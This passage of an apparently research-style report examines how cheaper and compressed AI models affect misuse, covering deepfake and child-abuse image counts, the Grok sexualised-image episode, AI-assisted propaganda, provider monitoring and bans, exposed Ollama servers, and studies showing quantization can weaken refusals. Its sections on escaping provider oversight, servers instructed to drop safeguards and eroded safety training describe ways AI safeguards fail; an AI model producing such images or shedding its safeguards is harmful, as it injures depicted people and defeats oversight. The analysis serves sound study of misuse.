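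Inference can also be the main cost when an AI agent tries to break into computer systems. Software can often test whether an attack has worked, so nobody needs to review the failures, and the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The working attacks on Firefox in an earlier section cost roughly $1,000 each. An agent that spends $50 per attempt and succeeds once in 20 tries would also cost $1,000 per success. If inference became ten times cheaper, each success would cost $100, and the attacker could try ten times as many targets for the same money. But switching to a weaker model that costs a tenth as much per attempt would save nothing if it succeeded only once in 200 tries.

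Automation may still leave people to do the last step of a fraud, where the money changes hands. Herley points out that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the bank accounts they have to recruit and manage people to move the money. The syndicates that Gressel and colleagues studied also give the final stage of a scam to their most senior staff, because one mistake there can waste weeks of work. If every earlier step becomes cheap, the supply of people who can do the last one may limit how much fraud a syndicate can carry out.

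## What the record of deepfakes and machine-written propaganda shows

Cost estimates show how much money cheap generation could save a misuser, but not how much misuse has happened. Nobody has a full count, because people who make sexual deepfakes or propaganda seldom report it. Researchers instead count public traces such as downloads, website visits and posts, and many of those counts have risen steeply since 2022. But as models got cheaper to run over those years, they also became better, easier to use and more often free to download, so a rising count doesn't by itself show the effect of lower running costs.

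### Downloads of deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the largest count for images. The researchers searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for variants of open-weight models adapted to depict a particular person, and found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled by hand a smaller set of variants from Civitai and a second site. Of the roughly 2,080 that depicted a real person, 96 percent depicted a woman.

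Making a variant takes only a good consumer graphics card. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded variants to Civitai, half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Few of them were probably motivated by tips, since all the uploaders together received only about $1,500.

Download counts don't show how many images people made. Someone may download fifty variants and never use them, or download one and privately make thousands of images. The counts also don't show how many of the images were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the variants "sexy" and 0.2 percent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off. The site was also new in November 2022, so part of the growth in variants reflects the growth of the site.

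The number of new variants jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux variants in the study depicted a real person. Flux was cheaper to adapt than earlier models, though not cheaper to run, and it also made better pictures. Because cost and quality changed together, the jump can't be clearly attributed to lower costs.

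Deleting variants after they have been published has a limited effect. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed links to 1,451 sexual variants that users of the anonymous forum 4chan had shared (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). Nearly all the links led to one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 percent of the archive's variants at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

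### What people make and ask for

Cui and colleagues also collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual images, and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, a third of them videos. About 56 percent depicted someone who wasn't a celebrity. The figure in earlier research was 4.7 percent, but the best-known earlier site allowed only celebrities, so the comparison exaggerates the change. The requests are better evidence of what users want, and requests for private people outnumbered requests for celebrities almost three to one.

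Open-weight models made most of this material. One family produced an estimated 42 percent of the fully synthetic images and a single model produced two-thirds of the videos, according to a commercial detector. But people on the forum also discuss hosted tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, accounted for 12.9 percent of the mentions of models on 4chan, and Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight family, for 11.7 percent.

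Volunteers make the requested images for free. For a volunteer with a suitable computer, the burden of running the model is mostly waiting time. One volunteer limited each requester to one video at a time. Users had linked to a general tutorial on video generation, much of which was about cutting the time for a clip from 50 minutes to 5. The most active volunteer posted 780 items in 41 days. If all of them had been such clips, they would have taken about 16 hours of computing a day at the slower speed and under two hours at the faster one. This is the most direct sign in these studies that efficiency affects how much one person can produce, but it rests on one tutorial, and nobody measured whether output rose after people read it.

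### Child sexual abuse images

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. That was 14 percent more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

The kind of material changed much more than the total did. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos, a rise of 26,362 percent, which implies that analysts had found only 13 the year before. If the two releases count in the same way, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65 percent of the AI videos were in the most serious legal category,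 compared with 43 percent of videos that didn't involve AI.

Counting reports instead of images gives a much steeper rise. The Internet Watch Foundation received 193 reports containing realistic AI material in 2024 and 491 in 2025, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain a single picture or a large collection, so the two counts can move differently. Both depend on where analysts look and whether they can tell a synthetic image from a photograph. The fall in still images could mean that offenders switched to video, or that analysts now mistake the best synthetic pictures for real ones.

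The rise in video came as open video models improved greatly and became practical to run at home. It is equally consistent with efficiency spreading misuse and with offenders having waited for better quality.

### Websites and chatbots that do the work

Many people who make sexual deepfakes use websites and never run a model themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined 31 such websites and found that they received a combined 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. Some visitors will have left without making an image, and others may have made several. The institute also counted 410,592 mentions of the tools online over five years, more than 70 percent of them on the social network X. Many of these mentions seemed to come from bots, so they are a poor measure of demand.

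These services can cost as little as 6 cents an image, according to earlier research that Cui and colleagues cite. That is already close to free for someone who wants one picture of a classmate, so a further fall in the services' computing costs would change little.

Surveys of schools give some idea of how many people are affected, but their results differ. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. 404 Media reports 40 percent, from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. The higher figure probably includes deepfakes that weren't sexual.

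The Grok episode was far larger than anything researchers had recorded on the specialist sites. Grok's account on X edits pictures at users' request and posts the results publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

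Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH's results. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a separate set of more than 20,000.

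| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not given |

Different definitions explain much of the difference between the CCDH's estimate and the newspaper's. The CCDH's estimate also covers two more days. It includes pictures that Grok invented from a description as well as edited photos of real people, because the group didn't look at users' requests (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, from which it estimated a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

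Even the lowest total for Grok images is far larger than earlier collections. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. But many of the Grok images showed people in swimwear, so file counts are a poor measure of relative harm.

### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

The best evidence on propaganda concerns a single website. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, which posed as an American news outlet. The site spread more than a dozen invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one that claimed the Ukrainian president had bought yachts. Most of the site's other articles were there to make it look like a real newspaper.

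Until September 2023, the site copied those articles almost word for word, mainly from a right-wing American site and from Russian state media. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the copied text stopped and the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including reminders about which political party to favour. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November and compared those from before and after the switch.

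The site's daily output rose 2.4-fold after the switch. Output had slowed in the two months before it, so the researchers made the estimate more conservative by using an earlier, busier period as the baseline.

To measure range, they used software that identified 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

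where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how many topics each article mixes, not how many the site covers. A site with one article purely about guns and another purely about football would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. Before the switch, the site relied on outlets that already had the slant its operators wanted. Afterwards it could take articles from Fox News and have the model add the slant, or translate them from Russian.

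To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a pool of ten from each period. Articles from both periods increased readers' agreement with their main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Wack and colleagues see this as consistent with an earlier experiment on GPT-3 propaganda, which had 8,221 American participants, according to Stanford HAI. Neither experiment shows how many people the real articles reached or persuaded.

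The extra output can't be attributed to cheaper text. Wack and colleagues don't know what the site spent, and they acknowledge that other things in the operation may have changed at the same time. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so GPT-3 added a new running cost. But it saved the labour of rewriting articles to order, or of finding ones that needed no rewriting.

The timing also suggests that lower prices did not cause the switch in 2023. At GPT-3's 2020 price of $60 per million tokens, an article that took 2,000 tokens to read and rewrite would have cost 12 cents, and all 22,889 articles would have cost less than $3,000. A state-backed operation could have afforded that in 2020. Better models, easier access or greater familiarity with them seem more likely reasons.

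The analytics company Graphika studied nine influence campaigns and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI, often with poor results, according to an NBC News report copied to a discussion forum (BumRushDaShow, 2025, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*). An investigator at the disinformation-tracking company Alethea says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such campaigns. That would be an access effect, but it is one expert's judgement, given without a count of firms.

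### Elections in 2024 and 2026

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan review all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned version of it to read out his typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Fakes that need no AI, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were also far more common than AI fakes, and one American list contained seven times as many.

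The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in a primary. The recording took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who ordered the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, so saving the few hundred dollars an impersonator might have charged hardly mattered.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution and demand for claims that suit people's views limit misinformation more than production costs do. Their cost comparison is convincing when a campaign shows everybody the same fake, but less so when it wants a different fake for each audience, since a thousand fakes cost $300,000 at $300 each and $1,000 at $1 each. WIRED's list also includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

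*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate study from the one on DC Weekly, found that political consultants and influencers usually make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. On this account, legal and reputational risks limit deepfakes more than cost, quality or distribution do.

American campaigns used far more AI two years later. In the 2026 midterm elections they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, give earlier totals from the same election:

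| Count published or ending in | Ads with AI content | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |

The project finds these ads through disclaimers, news reports and its staff's own viewing, so it misses any whose AI content nobody recognises. Many of the ads it finds aren't misuse. Some, for example, only use AI in place of stock footage. Others are deepfakes, such as an ad for Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, that showed his opponent writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. More than 70 percent of the ads up to October carried no disclosure that they contained AI.

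Campaigns paid these sums to show the ads, not to make them. The October figures average about $620,000 per ad. If an ordinary commercial costs $50,000 to make and an AI version costs $1,000, the campaign saves only about 7 percent of its total bill. So the 2026 ads show that Kapoor and Narayanan's findings on how little campaigns used AI in 2024 are out of date, but the ads also support the argument that distribution is the larger expense. A candidate for local office, who might spend only a few thousand dollars showing an ad, would save a much larger share.

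Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending up to October. They say AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). But Democrats could have bought the same tools at the same price. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are less likely to object to AI ads, and that the video tools had existed for a couple of years before campaigns adopted them.

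### Separating cost from everything else that changed

Much of this evidence compares an earlier period with a later one. Running a model of a given quality kept getting cheaper throughout, but the trend in misuse alone doesn't show how much of any increase came from lower prices. Suppose the price halves in a year and misuse doubles. If the lower price caused the whole increase, the price elasticity (e in the earlier formula) is 1. But if better and easier tools would have raised misuse by 60 percent on their own, the lower price accounts for only a 25 percent rise, and e is about 0.3.

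Grok users could edit pictures for free both before and after Musk's post, yet the number of images rose 14-fold. The difference between the two American parties also arose without a difference in price. Publicity and attitudes can evidently change how much people use a tool. Price may still matter, because the surge might have been much smaller if each image had cost a dollar.

X's next step was closer to a test of price. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But public anger was also growing, and paying requires card details, which may put off someone who wants to stay anonymous. People without a subscription could also still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). So the fall isn't a reliable measure of how sensitive these users are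 to price.

Cui and colleagues provide another rough comparison. With one family of models, a video clip costs about 17 times as much as an image through a hosted service, and running a video model at home takes about three times as much graphics memory. Even so, a third of the deepfakes on the 4chan board were videos, so some makers clearly accept the higher cost for a more realistic result. A snapshot of the board can't show how many more people would make videos if the cost fell.

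The cost of running a model can also influence the other causes, such as ease of use. If each of Grok's 4.4 million images cost xAI 2 cents, the total would be $88,000, which a large company can easily spend on attracting users. At $2 an image, the total would be $8.8 million, and xAI would probably have charged for the feature from the start. Cheap inference therefore helps explain why easy, free tools exist. A study that treated ease of use as a wholly separate cause would understate the effect of efficiency.

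A better comparison needs a date on which running a model became cheaper and little else changed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a law, but its method would suit this comparison. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones. MrDeepFakes shut down a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked weekly activity in the deepfake sections of three other forums. For each forum, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of its other pornographic sections weighted to closely follow activity in the deepfake section before the two events. They used this mix to estimate what deepfake activity would have been without those events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, so the closure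 and the coming law seem to have moved activity elsewhere without reducing it.

Researchers could study the effect of running cost by applying the same method to the release of software that makes an existing open-weight model faster, or lets it run in less memory, without improving its pictures. If deepfake posts then rose above the synthetic control, lower running cost would be the most likely reason. More people posting would suggest an access effect, while more posts from the same people would suggest a rebound effect. Researchers couldn't tell these apart on 4chan, where users are anonymous, but they could on the other two forums, which show usernames.

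Comparing deepfakes from a faster model with those from a rival overstates the faster model's effect if people switch to it from the rival. Suppose weekly deepfakes from the faster model rise from 1,000 to 1,600, while those from the rival rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The apparent effect is 400 a week. But if 100 of the faster model's deepfakes came from people who would otherwise have used the rival, the true effect is only 200, because each of those 100 was added to the faster model's count and subtracted from the rival's. Other kinds of pornography make a safer comparison, since a faster image model gives few people a reason to switch between those and deepfakes.

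For text, providers already have the data to test whether price limits misuse. A provider that raises the price of an unchanged model, as DeepSeek did in August 2026, could count the accounts it closes for spam or fraud before and after the rise, and compare the change with that for a model whose price stayed the same. Some spammers would move to a cheaper host, so spam would fall more at that provider than across the internet as a whole. If it didn't fall even there, that would be good evidence that price wasn't holding those spammers back.

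## What changes when a model runs outside its provider's control

A provider can count and ban spammers only because their requests pass through its computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no company sees the requests, so nobody can count the spammers or cut them off. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights and those other services apply, such as a social network's removal of fake accounts.

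### What a provider can do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles suspected misuse of its Claude models. Staff find suspicious activity through detection tools and outside tips, investigate it, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts, and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. Google combines bans with protections inside its Gemini models and with classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful requests or answers. Providers can also limit how much each customer uses a model and report crimes to the police.

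Most of these controls depend on who owns the computer:

| Control | Developer's own service | Open-weight model hosted by another company | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Yes, unless someone has changed the weights | Yes, unless someone has changed the weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | If the host adds them | If the user adds them |
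| Logs and monitoring | Yes | If the host keeps them | No |
| Limits on use, bans, reports to police | Yes | Up to the host | No |
| Withdrawing or correcting the model | Yes | Up to the host | No |

Companies that host open-weight models can monitor their customers much as OpenAI does. But each host sets its own rules, and a ban by one doesn't bind the others. Compression lets people move from the middle column to the last one.

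A provider can have these controls and still use them badly. Grok ran on xAI's own computers while it posted millions of sexualised images. Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. Musser's estimate of what monitoring costs propagandists falls sharply once they can switch to a good open-weight model.

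### What misuse reports catch, and what they miss

A provider that monitors its model can detect misuse without being able to stop it, as one account that OpenAI banned shows. In mid-October 2025, the user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other documents described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. It had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it used open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines.

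The refusal didn't stop the campaign. OpenAI found out about the local models only because someone involved also used ChatGPT for office work. But the campaign seems to have achieved very little. The user said that social media platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each. The platforms could remove those accounts regardless of which model had written the posts.

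Monitoring can also reveal how a criminal business operates. The fake dating agency that targeted Indonesian men used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse its finances, and write daily reports estimating how much money it could take from each target. A few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, hacking, surveillance and biological misuse. Some individuals hacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes these attacks as cheaper, not new. The attackers used a closed, hosted model, so misuse can spread to less skilled people even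 where a provider keeps full control.

Anthropic also counts distilling Claude without permission as misuse. If the owner of the resulting model publishes its weights, abilities that Anthropic monitors in Claude can end up on machines that nobody monitors.

These reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. More seriously, no provider can report what happens on private machines. Suppose 800 groups misuse hosted models, and providers catch and ban 30 percent of them, or 240. If 400 of the 800 then switch to models on their own machines, bans fall to 120, although no group has stopped.

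People a provider has refused or banned have the most reason to run their own model, so the reports may miss some of the most determined misusers. In October 2025 OpenAI said that the groups it banned increasingly seemed to use several AI models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video models, so OpenAI could see the prompts but not any videos made from them.

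Google can detect some misuse of models it doesn't run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on monitoring of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's investigations start with the victim, so they can uncover an attack whichever model the attacker used. The November edition covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting generative AI, including systems in which several AI agents work together.

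Even so, investigators have to recognise that an attacker used AI, and the attack may leave no evidence of which model. The approach also works better for break-ins than for propaganda or sexual deepfakes, because victims of those seldom hire a security company.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Some owners leave their private machines open to the internet, where outsiders can detect them. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but owners can change that setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, searched for exposed Ollama servers with Censys, which scans the internet. Its January 2026 report, *Silent Brothers*, counts 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer were reachable at any one time. About 36 percent of the servers appeared only once,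 while a core of about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings.

The scans are rare evidence of which models people choose to run themselves. Of the formats the researchers observed, 72 percent were 4-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was on 48 percent of the servers. The most common model size, 8 to 14 billion parameters, was on 26 percent of them.

The Q4_K_M compression format uses about 5 bits per weight, including scaling factors, so models with 8 to 14 billion weights take up between 5 and 9 GB. At 16 bits per weight, they would take up between 16 and 28 GB. A gaming card with 12 GB of memory can therefore hold any of these models when compressed, but none at 16 bits.

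So people mostly run compressed models on these machines. It is harder to say what they would do without compression. Some would settle for a smaller model. Others may have had room for a larger file but accepted the default, since Ollama usually downloads a 4-bit version unless the user picks another.

The study provides much less evidence about misuse, because the scans recorded which models a server offered, not what people asked them to do. The researchers found at least 201 servers, or about one in 870, with standing instructions for the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scans could read only some of these instructions, and someone who had already removed a model's safety training wouldn't need them. People who use a model for crime may also be less likely to leave it open to strangers.

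SentinelLABS is more worried about what strangers could do with the servers. A spammer who finds one can generate text for free while the owner pays for the electricity. Cheaper inference would not save that spammer any money, though model compression may be the reason the server exists. Nearly half of the servers also advertised that their models could operate other software, which could let an intruder do more than generate text. SentinelLABS describes these as risks and does not count actual attacks.

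Some outside control remains. About a third of the servers were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can switch off a customer's machine. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where often nobody can do this.

### Whether compression weakens refusals

When a model runs on a private machine, its trained refusals may be the only safeguard left, so it matters whether they survive compression. Developers usually test safety on the full-precision model. In August 2026 Jokar warned that these results don't automatically transfer to a compressed copy. People who design compression methods check that the copy still predicts text well and scores well on tests, but those checks are not sensitive to changes in safety behaviour.

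Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-resafe* that safety got worse both when they rounded a finished model's weights and when they trained the model with rounding in mind. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 compressed versions of four models and found that no method was consistently the safest.

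The largest losses appear in Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), an audit of 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, answer quality held up but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose quality score rose. Anyone who checked only quality could easily have approved all ten.

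Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Q4_K_M did far better, changing the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of six models according to an AI judge, although one of the six still failed the audit's overall check. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the AI judge's results sometimes differed widely from those of a simpler program that looked for refusal phrases. But all ten cases still met Kadadekar's definition of a hidden danger after a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers.

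Relative figures can make a small change look large. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) gave five models 450 harmful medical requests and found that 4-bit compression cut one medical model's refusals by 28 percent. That model refused only 10.2 percent of the requests before compression and 7.3 percent after, a difference of about 13 requests. The choice of model mattered much more, since refusal rates among the uncompressed models ranged from 10 to 75 percent.

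For a clinic, losing useful answers may matter more than the change in refusals. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that 4-bit compression barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's score on one set of medical exam questions but cut its score on open-ended medical conversations by 23 percent. The 23 percent figure is rough because each model graded its own answers. At 8 bits, the losses were mostly small.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, suggests that such audits disagree because many answers are close calls between refusing and complying, which a tiny change in the weights can tip either way. In one test, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts even for 8-bit copies, which are almost identical to the original, but the changes largely cancelled out. To tell whether compression has weakened a model's refusals, an audit therefore has to compare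 overall refusal rates, because a few examples of the compressed model answering what the original refused prove very little.

Kaya found that compressing two small models to 4 bits changed their safety in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of a set of harmful requests written to get past its safeguards before compression, and 34.8 percent afterwards. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B became less safe. In a test of how easily its refusals give way, harmful answers rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. A third model showed no significant change.

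To find the cause, Kaya copied the two models that had changed and added to their weights random errors matched in size to the real rounding errors. On average, these copies behaved much like the originals. Kaya also scaled the real errors up and down, and the shift in behavior grew roughly in proportion. With errors half the real size, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, just over half the full effect, while its ability to predict text barely changed.

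The shift therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding in each copy, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. When Kadadekar used GPTQ on Llama 3.2 3B, refusals fell by 21 points, but when Kaya used it on a model of the same name and size, compliance with harmful requests fell by 5 points. They used different prompts and software, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but no one could have predicted one from the other.

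Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either of the models Kaya tested it on, which fits Kadadekar's result. Since nearly half of the exposed servers use this format, most people who run compressed models at home probably have one that lost little of the original's safety training. This conclusion is tentative because the tests of Q4_K_M stop at about 7 billion parameters, and the most common models on the servers have between 8 and 14 billion.

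Some developers avoid the problem by publishing 4-bit weights themselves. Jokar's examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer can then run its safety tests on the version people download. Anyone else who compresses a model should compare the copy's refusals with the original's, or use 8 bits if memory allows.

### Safeguards that stay with the weights

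Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that even further training with no harmful purpose can weaken it. How compression affects refusals therefore matters less for determined misusers than for users who want the safeguards to work, such as schools and clinics. These users can also repair a compressed model, for example with a method Chen and colleagues developed to restore safety behaviour that quantization had damaged.

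A sturdier defence is to remove documents about dangerous knowledge from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Safety training teaches a model not to share what it knows. Rounding the weights can't restore knowledge that filtering kept out of the model.

In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models of about 7 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, over ten times more than models with earlier kinds of protection could. But they could still use dangerous information if it was included in the prompt.

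Filtering a model's training data makes it more expensive, but not impossible, to give the model dangerous knowledge later. Someone with enough of the right text and computing power could presumably teach it what was filtered out, and cheaper training will make that easier.

The method also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing propaganda or a scammer's love letters takes the same command of language as writing a lesson plan, so a developer can't filter out one and keep the other. The method partly works for image models. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, but people can easily add new material with a single graphics card, as the thousands of celebrity variants on Civitai show.

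A developer has to decide before training begins what to filter out of the training data. If people later find an unexpected harmful use, the provider of a hosted model can start blocking it within days. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it.

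## What trials in health, education and public services have found

In the African trials that measured patients' health or pupils' learning, the model always ran in a data centre, although clinics and schools may want one on their own devices. Several education trials found higher test scores. The largest health trial found no significant effect on whether treatment succeeded. Developers of offline health tools have so far published feasibility tests and scores on sets of questions, and no trial of an offline tool seems to have measured effects on patients or pupils.

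### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether a language model improves patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial took place in private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see most patients. They randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an assistant built into the clinics' record system. It sent the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o on OpenAI's computers and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red light. The other 51 officers used the same record system without the assistant.

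The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

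The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the assistant, but the odds of failure were 23 percent lower after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The two results can differ in direction because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One busy clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assisted group and 401 to the other. If treatment failed more often at such clinics, the raw figures would make the assistant look worse than it was.

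The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The model cost 4 cents per patient. If it did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost only $8 in model fees.

The assistant did improve the officers' records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had it. Spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient, which more than covers the model's fees. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. These clinics already audited their staff's work, so a rural or public clinic might benefit more.

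### Better notes without better care

A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that better records may be a poor guide to the care patients get. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it, and revised it. The model was GPT-4, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans. For the ratings below, the physicians saw the plans in random order without labels.

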